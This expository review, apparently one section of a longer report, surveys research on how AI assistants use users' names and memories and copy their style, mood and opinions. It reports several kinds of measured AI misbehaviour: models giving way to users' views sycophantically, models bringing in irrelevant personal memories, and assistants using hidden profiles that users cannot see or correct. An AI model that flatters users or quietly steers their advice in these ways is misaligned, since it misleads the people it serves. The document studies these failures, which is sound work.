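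No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only the user's name with a current assistant and measured how people reacted. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) uses names that suggest a social trait, such as gender, to test whether models answer differently, but it does not measure users' reactions. A good experiment on users would have to keep the advice identical. Otherwise, people might prefer one answer because the model had tailored it to a guess about them based on their name.

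### Why a name might put people off

Some people may object because they never gave the assistant their name, which fits many of the complaints from April 2025. Someone who gives a company their name to pay a bill hasn't clearly agreed to have it appear in a document they are writing. The name on an account may also be one the person doesn't use. UWM's *Using customer names pays off* describes coffee-cup experiments in which customers who got the wrong name felt less respected. But the AI doctor had asked its patients what to call them, and it still seemed intrusive when it remembered. Either the medical history caused that reaction, or permission to use a name isn't enough to prevent it.

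The name may also annoy people because it does nothing for the task. Calling out "Dana" in a café gets the right coffee to her, and *The Starbucks Effect* found that customers liked shops that identified orders by name, though this could backfire where they were worried about privacy. Her name has no such use in a pesto recipe. An unnecessary name doesn't always put people off, since people in the professor and restaurant examples responded well even though using their names didn't improve the cookies or the food. But it offers no practical benefit to make up for any unease it causes, and in code or a document it can create extra work because someone has to take it out.

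A machine's familiarity may also seem false. The professor's students felt flattered because he could easily have forgotten them. ChatGPT has the name in the text it receives, so using it is no compliment. The Polish trainee also got her pupils' names from a list, but they thought she had remembered them. This would explain why people might like a human doctor using their name but dislike an AI doing so. Still, people came to like and trust Bickmore and Picard's computerised exercise adviser over a month, so friendly machines don't always fail.

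Using people's names might help a professor but not an assistant, most plausibly because the assistant's familiarity seems false. But the anger in April 2025 probably had more to do with where the names came from. If so, an assistant that occasionally uses a name Dana asked it to use should lose little trust, though it may not gain much either.

Names could still help companies get attention. Dana will notice an answer she has just asked for, with or without her name. But OpenAI's dots can text people who aren't using ChatGPT, and she could overlook those texts among everything else on her phone, as she could a marketing email. She might open more of the texts if they started with "Dana", even if she felt no warmer towards the sender.

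## When is it welcome to bring up earlier conversations?

An assistant might improve a recipe for Dana by using something she said last month, whereas using her name can't improve it. Mentioning what she said also shows her that the assistant keeps what she tells it, and may remind her of an evening she would rather forget. Early experiments tested both effects with chatbots much simpler than Dana's assistant.

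### Three weeks of flossing

In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) had 169 people talk to a chatbot about flossing once a week for three weeks. One version of the chatbot referred to earlier sessions only in general terms, another quoted what people had said, such as "My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss", and a third paraphrased it.

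People found the chatbots that quoted or paraphrased them more engaged and intelligent than the one that replied in general terms. But they were no more eager to keep using those chatbots, and they didn't write longer answers.

The evidence on privacy is weaker. Only one of the six privacy questions showed a statistically significant difference. People whose words the chatbot quoted were more worried than people who got the general version that it was collecting too much information about them. With so many comparisons, that one result could be due to chance. Paraphrasing had no significant effect on any of the six questions, and average concern was below the middle of the scale in every group.

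All three chatbots collected the same information, and every participant had agreed to have it stored. So if quoting did make people more worried, it was because it made them notice the storage. One participant recalled thinking "oh shit, they record everything" before deciding that it hardly mattered for dental hygiene. Some said their concern faded after the first time.

Cox and colleagues also interviewed 15 participants and showed them all three versions. Ten liked paraphrasing best, five liked quotation best, and all of them put the general version last. Some people who preferred quotation saw the chatbot as a tool and trusted their own words more than its summary. One felt that a paraphrase was more of a privacy issue because the chatbot would have to process the message instead of just storing it. A participant who had only seen the general version felt that the chatbot didn't care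 what answers it got.

### A doctor who remembers your hobbies

A 2024 experiment tested the recall of more personal details. According to Penn State's *Personal info and privacy control may be key to better visits*, 382 people had two online visits with a doctor, about two weeks apart. Like the 2021 experiment, it used a script for all three kinds of doctor: human, AI, and human with AI assistance. On the first visit, the doctor asked about work, family and favourite activities as well as health. On the second, the doctor either recalled medical or social details or asked the patient to repeat them. Everyone then received similar advice. At the end, half the patients could choose whether to save their information to the platform.

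Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *When an AI Doctor Gets Personal*, found that patients were more satisfied with an AI doctor that recalled social details about them, but only if they could choose whether it did. They thought it had made more effort to get to know them. Patients felt close to a human doctor even if the doctor didn't recall such details or offer the choice.

The AI doctor that seemed intrusive in 2021 had recalled patients' medical history as well as their names. A job or a hobby may be safer to bring up. The later result also needs some caution, because the researchers divided 382 people among so many versions of the visit that each had about 30 at most.

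Patients got the privacy choice only after the doctor had mentioned their hobbies, so they had no say over whether the hobbies came up. The choice may have reassured them about what would happen to the information next. Patients also perceived effort that wasn't real. Critics of personal cues worry about this kind of illusion, although here it only made people happier with the visit.

Both bots predate current assistants and could do little beyond their scripts. Some of the people who talked about flossing were surprised that a chatbot could remember a remark from the week before. Someone who has used ChatGPT's memory for a year wouldn't be surprised, so that reaction might matter less now, and what the assistant chooses to mention might matter more.

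### Do people prefer answers that use their memories?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Eighty-seven people built profiles from their ChatGPT histories and recent events in their lives, then compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, one with nine of the person's memories in its context and one with none.

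The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

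People did not clearly prefer answers that used memory, and they liked answers less when the model made a point of using it. Preferences also varied by model under the middle instruction, where people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 60% to 31%.

These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers picked, for each person, the 15 questions out of 100 where memory changed the answer most. They also told people to leave out sensitive information, so few of the memories can have been as sensitive as Dana's break-up. People's preferences weren't very stable either. When ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

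Memory may also add less to people's sense of closeness than critics assume. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some used a chatbot that remembered the earlier sessions, some used one given a summary of a survey they had filled in, and the rest used one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on talking to it repeatedly than on personalization. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells a personalized assistant, but they registered their plans before running the trial.

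### What people liked and what they minded

Interviews are better at showing why the same memory can please one person and upset another. They show what kinds of reaction exist, but not how common each one is, because the groups interviewed are small and far from random.

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people about what their AI companions remembered. Most used role-play or companion apps, and some also used general assistants. The interviewees liked it when a companion returned to something they had been doing together. One was pleased when the companion asked whether "the jasmine batch you made last time" had dried. Another liked it when a role-play character put the user's hand in his pocket, as he had done before, without saying that he remembered.

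Users disliked it when an assistant brought up concerns that were out of date or that they had tried to leave behind. An AI companion asked one user "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days earlier. Another user asked for an iced drink and was reminded to avoid cold things, based on an older preference. One companion kept returning to the details of a painful experience after the user had tried to move on. Another user had deliberately started a new conversation and didn't want a personal problem carried into the new task.

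The line about Dana's break-up has all of these faults. The break-up is months old, painful, and unrelated to the task she set. If the assistant had instead asked how last week's sourdough turned out, it would also have shown that it remembered her, but she might well have been pleased.

People differ especially over whether they want painful subjects brought up again. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one participant who had vented to a chatbot didn't want similar topics to come up next time. Six others wanted it to keep a comprehensive record, so that their conversations would have more continuity and depth. Another suggested a way to block a memory for a while and bring it back later, because people's feelings about the past change. An assistant that knows only that Dana once talked about a break-up can't tell which of these she wants.

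Zhang, Ma and colleagues (*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, 2025) interviewed 18 people in China, many of them students, about retrieval-based memory, which looks up stored details that seem relevant to a new question. People liked not having to explain a long assignment again. But one person's old questions about combustion turned up in material for an unrelated course, and another complained that ChatGPT shows when it updates a memory but not which memories it has used. Some of the 18 didn't know how the feature worked or whether it existed, so parts of the interviews record what they imagined rather than experienced.

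Seeing the record of what an assistant remembers can upset users more than any single remark. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users. They thought its memory, like a person's, could help build a relationship, but also saw it as more detailed than human memory, less forgetful and without emotion. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had remembered about them, and an assistant that never mentioned these things would only postpone that surprise.

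Some people want an assistant to forget what they told it, so avoiding the subject isn't enough for them. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted this information into 15 categories, which include emotionally vulnerable experiences as well as the usual sensitive data. They recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the cases don't show how common this is among users.

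### Putting the break-up through five checks

Guo and colleagues turned their interviews into a procedure called Reconsider, a set of instructions that a model receives together with a user's history. It tells the model to treat each memory as something it might use, and to put it through five checks before replying. A memory that fails one check can't make up for it by doing well on another. The break-up might fare like this when Dana asks for a recipe:

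| Check | What the model has to consider | The break-up at dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is it, how old is it, and is it still true? | It is Dana's, but it is months old, and she may have a new partner. |
| Permission | Does the user allow this use now? | She hasn't banned the subject, but she raised it in a different conversation, for a different purpose. |
| Added value | Would the answer be worse without it? | Slightly, if the recipe makes too much food. |
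| Timing | Is there a reason to use it now? | There is little reason, because she only asked for a recipe. |
| Scope | How much does the memory really support? | It shows that a relationship ended, not that she is eating alone tonight. |

The model then handles the memory in one of four ways:

- It ignores the break-up and gives an ordinary recipe.
- It uses the break-up silently, by writing the recipe for one person.
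- It mentions the break-up.
- It asks first, with a question that is easy to decline and doesn't give the memory away.

The timing check rules out mentioning the break-up. Using it silently to size the recipe would be less hurtful, but the recipe will be too small if Dana has invited a friend. Asking permission to use "something you told me in the spring" would be excessive for a pasta recipe, and would probably make her wonder what the assistant had in mind. The assistant would do best to ignore the break-up and ask how many people she is cooking for, which doesn't depend on memory. Guo and colleagues treat such a question as a request for facts, not for permission.

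The result depends on what Dana has asked for. If she asked why she had been sleeping badly since the spring, the break-up would be relevant and the assistant would have a good reason to raise it. If she had told the assistant never to mention the break-up again, the procedure would rule out hints as well.

Her nut allergy passes all five checks, but the procedure is less clear about whether the model should mention it. Silent use, as the procedure describes it, includes filtering out unsuitable options, so the model could leave out the pine nuts without comment. But someone with a serious allergy has good reason to want confirmation, and none of the checks covers how much harm a mistake would do. A model should probably mention a memory when the user's safety depends on it, even if the rest of the answer would be the same.

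### Testing the procedure

Guo and colleagues tested Reconsider on 80 invented scenarios with five models, and compared the answers with those the same models gave under a short set of basic rules. Two other models, GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1, judged the 400 pairs without being told which answer came from which method. GPT-6 Pro preferred Reconsider in 36.5% of pairs and the basic rules in 21.3%. Fable 5.1 preferred Reconsider in 50.8% and the basic rules in 28.0%. Each judge picked no winner in the remaining pairs.

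In one scenario, a user who had been anxious about an exam now wanted to celebrate. Under the basic rules, DeepSeek's model brought up the user's sleeplessness and fear of failing again by suggesting putting them aside. With Reconsider, its reply mentioned only that some of the recent tension could ease, then suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

The procedure can also make a model too cautious. Another user was sleeping badly and blamed "that thing". The history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Under the basic rules, Grok named both and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain. Both judges thought the second reply was worse.

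The improvement was clear for DeepSeek and Gemini, less clear for Grok, and uncertain for the GPT and Claude models. Guo and colleagues note that models did the judging, so the test can't show that users prefer the procedure. The two judges gave the same verdict on only 220 of the 400 pairs, and in a separate rating task each gave relatively higher ratings to models from its own company. The researchers also based the scenarios on the same interviews that shaped the procedure, which probably made the test easier. They plan to repeat the test with people who use AI companions.

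*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides independent evidence that model judges are poor substitutes for users. A model given a person's memories predicted their clear preferences only 60% of the time, and the automatic judges chose answers with memory far more often than people did. If the judges of Reconsider shared this bias, they may have underrated a procedure that often holds memories back.

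A follow-up test suggests that the five checks account for only part of the improvement. Reconsider also contains general advice on conversation, so Guo and colleagues tested the full version against one without the parts about memory, using DeepSeek and Claude. The full version won by 5.6 percentage points with one judge and 7.5 with the other. Across the same two models, it had beaten the basic rules by at least 20 points. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the general advice.

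### How often models misuse memory

Researchers call it over-personalization when an assistant uses personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive or flattering. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built a test of 1,700 items for it:

- Irrelevance items check whether a model drags personal details into a question that doesn't need them.
- Repetition items check whether it gives much the same answer to different questions.
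- Sycophancy items check whether it agrees with the user at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement.

The study tested six models, each without memory and with four different memory systems. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score by between 26% and 61%. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 83 out of 100 without memory and between 40 and 56 with it. On questions that had nothing to do with the user, its score fell from almost 100 to between 38 and 78. The near-perfect score is expected, since a model without memories can hardly bring up irrelevant ones, but the drop shows how often the models misused the memories they had.

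The memory systems contributed to the problem by often supplying memories when none was relevant. After adjusting for length, Hu and colleagues found that the models gave those memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question. Simple retrieval did less damage than systems that summarize a person's history or build a profile of them. The test didn't include OpenAI's newer memory, which also summarizes past conversations, and all six models tested are now old.

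Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models, most of them from 2025. They counted how often a model let a memory from one part of life intrude on an unrelated question, how often it gave way to a user's stored beliefs or identity, and how often it failed to use a memory that would have helped. These are the failure rates for some of the best-known models:

| Model | Irrelevant memory intruded | Gave way to the user's views or identity | Failed to use a helpful memory |
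|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Intrusions were most common when memories of someone's education turned up in answers about health. The 53% failure rate overstates how often users would meet such problems, because the researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail. For the first two columns, they also counted a case as a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. If the attempts were independent, that rate would mean about a 22% chance of failure for a single answer. The real figure is probably higher, because a model that fails a case once is likely to fail it again, but it is still well below 53%.

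GPT-4o rarely brought up irrelevant memories, but it also missed half of the chances to use a helpful one. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, so a model can leave out irrelevant memories and still use helpful ones.

Filtering the memories before they reach the model is harder to get right. When Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories worded very similarly to the question, irrelevant intrusions fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. A filter that strict would probably drop Dana's allergy, because "What should I make for dinner?" isn't worded much like "allergic to nuts". Having another model choose the memories worked better, reducing intrusions to 31% while failures rose only from 19% to 27%.

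### Should assistants use memories without mentioning them?

An assistant could avoid most of the complaints in the interviews by using what it remembers without mentioning it. Dana would get her recipe for one, and nothing would remind her of the break-up. Companies would also get fewer complaints. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on when Bing first introduced memory. The team wanted to let users see and edit their profiles, but found users "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and "had to hide it".

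Hiding the profiles spared people an insult, but it also kept them from correcting the profiles. If a profile describes someone as a narcissist, the assistant may give them different advice about a quarrel with their sister, and they wouldn't know why.

How much this matters depends on what the memory changes. If the assistant silently makes Dana's recipe smaller, she can see the quantities and double them. But suppose she asks whether to take a job in another city, and it recommends going, partly because it remembers the break-up and thinks she needs a fresh start. The advice would appear to be about the job. If the assistant mentioned its reason, she might be annoyed, but she could reply that she got over the break-up months ago. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) raises a similar concern about facts and news.

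An assistant also needs permission to use a memory it doesn't mention. Guo and colleagues write, "Implicit use is still use." If Dana tells the assistant to leave the break-up out of things, and it keeps adjusting its advice because of the break-up without mentioning it, it only appears to have followed her instruction. Reconsider can't guarantee that this won't happen, because the model still receives the memory and may be influenced by it. To guarantee that, the software would have to remove the memory before the model saw it.

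People don't always prefer an assistant to stay silent about what they said earlier, either. The interviewees who compared the three flossing chatbots all ranked last the one that never repeated their remarks. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated a chatbot with memory lower when they couldn't see what it remembered, and higher when they could. But none of these studies shows how people would react to the same tailored answer with and without a mention of their earlier remarks. The lowest-ranked flossing chatbot gave general replies instead of silently using people's remarks, and the people who judged answers to their own questions were comparing memory with no memory.

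When a user has disclosed something serious, an assistant can let them down by not mentioning it later. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated long series of conversations between an assistant with memory and users modelled on 22 real people's chat histories. Halfway through, the simulated user had a crisis involving anxiety, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. When the user didn't bring the crisis up again, 59% to 83% of the relevant sessions, depending on the type of crisis, lacked support that clinicians expected. The most common omissions were following up and helping to plan the next steps.

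These simulations used an open-weight model, Gemma 4, and simulated users, so the rates may not carry over to ChatGPT or to real people. The assistant also made the opposite mistake of recommending long-term steps before the user was ready, though less often when the user returned to the subject themselves. A break-up is rarely a crisis of this kind. But if Dana had told her assistant that she didn't feel safe on her own, it would be far better for the assistant to ask how she was the next time they talked than to give her a recipe for one person and tactfully avoid the subject.

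## What happens when an assistant copies a user's style, mood or opinions?

An assistant can adapt to someone without remembering anything about them, by copying the style, mood or opinions in their latest message. Suppose Dana writes, "ugh my sister forgot my birthday AGAIN, i'm so done with her." The assistant could copy her style by replying in lower case with an "ugh" of its own. It could copy her mood by sounding angry with her sister, or copy her opinion by agreeing that she should stop speaking to her sister.

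A reply can copy a user's style, mood and opinions all at once, or only some of them. A calm, formal reply can agree with everything Dana wrote, and a slangy one can tell her to ring her sister. The risks also differ, since awkward slang makes Dana cringe, while misplaced agreement may lead her to fall out with her sister over a birthday card.

### Waitresses and virtual heads

People unconsciously copy each other's postures and gestures. Psychologists call this the chameleon effect, and many think it helps people get along. *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren et al., 2003) describes a well-known restaurant experiment in which a waitress repeated some customers' orders word for word. Those customers left larger tips. Repeating an order also shows that the waitress has heard it correctly, so good service may explain the larger tips as much as any feeling of closeness does.

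In Bailenson and Yee's *Digital Chameleons* (2005), people listened to an argument from a virtual agent that either copied their head movements four seconds later or replayed another participant's. They found the copying agent more persuasive and rated it more favourably. According to The Psychologist, the researchers warned that "algorithmic mimics may become commonplace", copying users as subtly or as obviously as their designers wanted.

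Later experiments give less reason for alarm. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) first had 50 people take turns describing photos with two avatars, one of which copied their head and upper-body movements. People felt slightly more rapport with the copying avatar but didn't trust it more. They then registered a second experiment in advance, with 40 people and four avatars, and found that copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. People also walked through a virtual maze and followed the avatars' directions about 63% of the time, whether or not an avatar had copied them. Hale and Hamilton concluded that their first result may have been a false positive.

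These results apply only to people who didn't notice the copying, because the analysis excluded those who did. When the avatar copied people after a one-second delay, 11 of 36 noticed, compared with 1 of 26 after a three-second delay.

Copying can make people like the copier less even if they don't notice it. In *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*, Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020) had 117 people explain ketchup, light bulbs and other groceries to a virtual man. For some, he mirrored their head movements. For others, he turned to his own left when they turned to theirs, so they saw him turn the opposite way. This second group liked him less than people he didn't copy, though none of them reported noticing the copying. Mirroring did not make people like him more than no copying in the main planned analysis, although some later analyses favoured it.

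Casasanto and colleagues also note a problem with older experiments, in which actors had to avoid copying people. Holding back a natural habit can make someone seem stiff, so the actors may have put people off by not copying them, rather than won them over by copying. The restaurant study partly avoids this problem because its second part also compared tips with those left before the experiment began, and copying still brought in more.

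Copying someone's head movements is very different from copying their slang, so we can't infer from the virtual reality experiments what happens in a text chat. But the experiments give reason to doubt that copying people reliably makes them more trusting.

### Measuring a matched style

Researchers often measure similarity of style in text with a score called language style matching. It counts function words, the small words such as "I", "the" and "of" that hold sentences together, and ignores the subject of the conversation. People choose these words with little thought, so using them in similar ways may be a sign of rapport.

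The usual formula compares how often each person uses one type of function word. If these words make up *a* percent of one person's text and *b* percent of the other's, the score is:

1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0 means that only one of the two uses that type of word. (Researchers add a tiny number to the bottom of the fraction, so that they never divide by zero.) Here is an invented example for Dana and her assistant:

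| Type of word | Dana | Assistant | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 12% | 8% | 1 − 4/20 | 0.80 |
| Articles | 3% | 9% | 1 − 6/12 | 0.50 |
| Prepositions | 10% | 15% | 1 − 5/25 | 0.80 |

The average is 0.70. A full calculation usually covers nine types of word. The assistant could raise the score by using fewer articles, as Dana does when she types quickly.

Between people, higher scores are associated with more rapport and more stable relationships. That doesn't show that matching causes either, since people who already like each other may start to talk alike. The score also doesn't capture the slang Dana would be most likely to notice, such as "lowkey slaps". That phrase contains no function words, so an assistant could copy it without changing its score much. An assistant could also match her use of articles perfectly and still sound nothing like her.

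### The chatbot that seemed to adapt less

*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) tested whether people like a chatbot more when it follows their style. In the study, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. For half of the participants, Kagami kept to one style, which its instructions described as "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the other half, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the person's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction for the model, for example to be casual, friendly and social.

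The researchers also varied Kagami's picture. Some people saw no picture, some chose one of seven cartoon animals, and some described an animal for an image generator to draw, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses. This gave six groups of about 27 people, none of whom knew which style they had.

People were less satisfied with the adaptive version than with the fixed one, by 0.35 standard deviations. They also found it less personalized and less like a living being. They even thought it adapted less to the way they talked, rating it 3.74 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.14 for the fixed version, a gap of 0.48 standard deviations. Ratings of trust and rapport were also higher for the fixed version, but not significantly.

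The pictures had a separate effect. People who had designed an animal felt more rapport with Kagami than people who had picked a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53). Brandt and Wang conclude that giving users creative control builds rapport. But neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no picture, so the ready-made animals may instead have lowered rapport.

Brandt and Wang suspect that the adaptive version changed its tone so often that it no longer seemed to have a coherent personality. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they didn't test it. Their questionnaire asked whether the chatbot's style was consistent, which would have been a useful check, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

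The experiment is also a weaker test of copying than it appears. The adaptive version got a new instruction about tone before every reply, but when the researchers calculated style matching from the chat logs, they found no significant difference between the two versions on average. The fixed version's score did drift down as the chat went on, while the adaptive version's held steadier. A better model with a gentler method, such as adjusting its style slowly over many messages, might please people more.

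The results for satisfaction and personalization are also fairly weak. The study compared the two styles on seven main ratings, and none of the differences would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The difference in how adaptive the chatbot seemed is stronger evidence. It suggests that a friendly chatbot can feel tailored to people when it isn't, and that their impressions are a poor guide to how much it is adapting.

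Some people enjoy copied style. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, describes ten participants who liked the styles, words and names that their assistants adopted, such as "mate" and "brother". When one of them wrote "lol", the assistant opened its reply with "LOL, of course I remember!" Another had asked the assistant to talk more conversationally. Someone who asks for a tone knows why the assistant is using it, whereas Kagami's users didn't know why its tone kept changing. If Dana asked her assistant to keep things casual, she would know why it wrote "ok this pesto lowkey slaps", even if she disliked it.

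### Sharing a mood

Copying someone's mood can be harder to distinguish from kindness. If Dana is furious with her sister, the assistant can sound furious too, or it can acknowledge that she is hurt without sounding angry. Krook objects that emotional mirroring displays empathy the chatbot doesn't have. That objection applies to both replies, but only the angry one is likely to make the quarrel worse.

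Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested whether giving a model information about a user makes it validate the user's emotions more. They gave nine models questions posted on Reddit, once with no information about the user and once with an invented profile that covered details such as age, job and personality. Another model then picked the more validating answer. It picked the one written with the profile 66% of the time for requests for personal advice and 64% of the time for questions about whether the user had behaved badly, compared with the 50% expected if the profile made no difference.

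The profiles didn't include how the person felt at that moment, so the models weren't copying a mood. They seem to have become more soothing just because they had a person to address. Their answers also hedged more. Kelley and Riedl point out that real users may take warm, hedged language as agreement, even if a careful reader would see no agreement in it. If Dana is angry when she reads "it makes complete sense that you're done with her", she may well take it as advice.

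### When the assistant shares your opinion

People respond much more strongly to a shared opinion than to a shared personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the UK spent a few minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with a GPT-5 chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the topic, and to sound extroverted or introverted. By chance, some people got a chatbot that matched their own opinion or personality, which the researchers had measured beforehand.

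In one experiment, people trusted a chatbot more if it shared their opinion, and found it warmer and more competent. A matching personality brought no such benefit, and introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did. The chatbot was given its instructions before the conversation started, so it wasn't copying anyone. But the experiment shows that an assistant could benefit from copying a user's opinions, and might benefit little from copying their personality.

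People also rated the chatbots that agreed with them as more persuasive, although they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of that change may be a statistical effect, because people who give a strong opinion in one survey tend to give a slightly milder one the next time. If they have just talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them, this looks like persuasion.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied a chatbot that changed its position to suit some users. It first gave 224 Americans a balanced overview of driverless cars and asked what they thought. With some people, it then took their side and played down the other. With the rest, it kept presenting both sides. In both groups, it praised some people warmly and was neutral and professional with others.

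When the chatbot took people's side, it made them less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in what it told them. Sun and Wang treat irritation and looking for flaws as signs of reactance, or resistance to pressure. People who felt less reactance tended to think the chatbot more reliable and to be more eager to use it again, but they did not feel more attached to it.

Whether the chatbot seemed sincere depended on its manner. These are its average scores for authenticity, out of seven:

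| Manner | Took the person's side | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot praised people and agreed with them, 26 were sceptical about it, nearly half of that group if the groups were equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. When it agreed in a neutral tone, some people took the agreement as a sign that they were right. "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars," one man wrote. He didn't believe that the chatbot's programming had made it agree, although it had been instructed to.

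Sun and Wang conclude that neutral agreement increases trust and gushing agreement reduces it. Their evidence is indirect because the paper gives no average trust scores for the four groups. The paper does show that manner and agreement together affected how authentic the chatbot seemed, and that people who found it more authentic trusted it more. One of the three authenticity questions asked whether the chatbot was pretending to please its users, so the score partly measures whether people noticed the flattery. Participants also saw little difference between the two manners, rating them 4.97 and 4.81 for warmth and praise.

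Even so, the comments suggest why copied opinions are harder to notice than copied slang. Dana knows how she types, so she can recognise her own slang when the assistant uses it. But if she believes her opinion is correct, she should expect a sensible adviser to share it. The assistant could give her the same answer whether it had weighed the arguments or was just copying her opinion.

### How a user's history affects agreement

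PersistBench measured sycophancy, or giving way to a user's views, in cases chosen to make models fail. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead used the chat histories of 38 American students. Over two weeks, they asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 queries each.

The researchers then gave five models ten stories based on Reddit posts in which other users had decided the writer was in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" The models answered with no history, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations and an instruction to personalize. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

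| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The changes come from a statistical model that allows for differences between users, so adding them to the first column gives only a rough total, about 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations, and Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalize may be partly responsible. All five models are from 2025, and the newest, GPT 5.1, showed no significant increase, so memory doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

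A long context or an instruction to personalize may just make some of these models more lenient towards everyone, rather than making them copy the students' opinions. Some also became more agreeable after the researchers gave them long, impersonal conversations from a public dataset, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. How well a model understood a student's personality also made no significant difference.

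In a test closer to copying, Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The models answered with and without each student's history, and the students rated how well the answers reflected their own views. History alone made no significant difference. But when a model could guess a student's politics very accurately, students rated its answers a quarter to half a point closer to their views, on a four-point scale, than when it couldn't guess at all.

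A user would find this kind of copying very hard to spot. The question asks for one policy, and many would be reasonable choices. A conservative might get an explanation of border security and a liberal one of a path to citizenship. Both explanations could be accurate, and the assistant wouldn't have to state an opinion. Dana also sees only her own assistant's answer, whereas the students could compare two side by side.

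### Advice and debate

Personalization can also make a model less likely to accept a user's assumptions. In Kelley and Riedl's study, the judge compared advice given with and without a profile of the user, and found the advice with the profile more accepting of the user's framing only 27% of the time. The profile had no consistent effect on how the models assigned blame when users asked whether they had behaved badly.

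Debates, in which a model argued for a position and a simulated user then strongly agreed or disagreed, gave the opposite result. When the model had a user profile, its reply was more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time. In Qwen3 235B, which the researchers examined more closely, a few demographic facts were enough to produce this effect, but neutral text was not. The finding on neutral text differs from what Jain and colleagues found with impersonal conversations, though the two teams used different models and tests.

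Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role. They think a model acting as an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer uses them to avoid conflict. But they didn't test models on the same question in both roles. The advice questions had been cut down to short queries, often with no opinion for the model to adopt, while users in the debates stated theirs outright. The models may yield more in debates simply because the user has stated an opinion.

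Challenging a user's framing doesn't always lead to good advice, either. If a profile describes Dana as anxious, the assistant might tell her that her anxiety is causing the trouble with her sister. That wouldn't be copying her opinion, but it could still be wrong and rather insulting.

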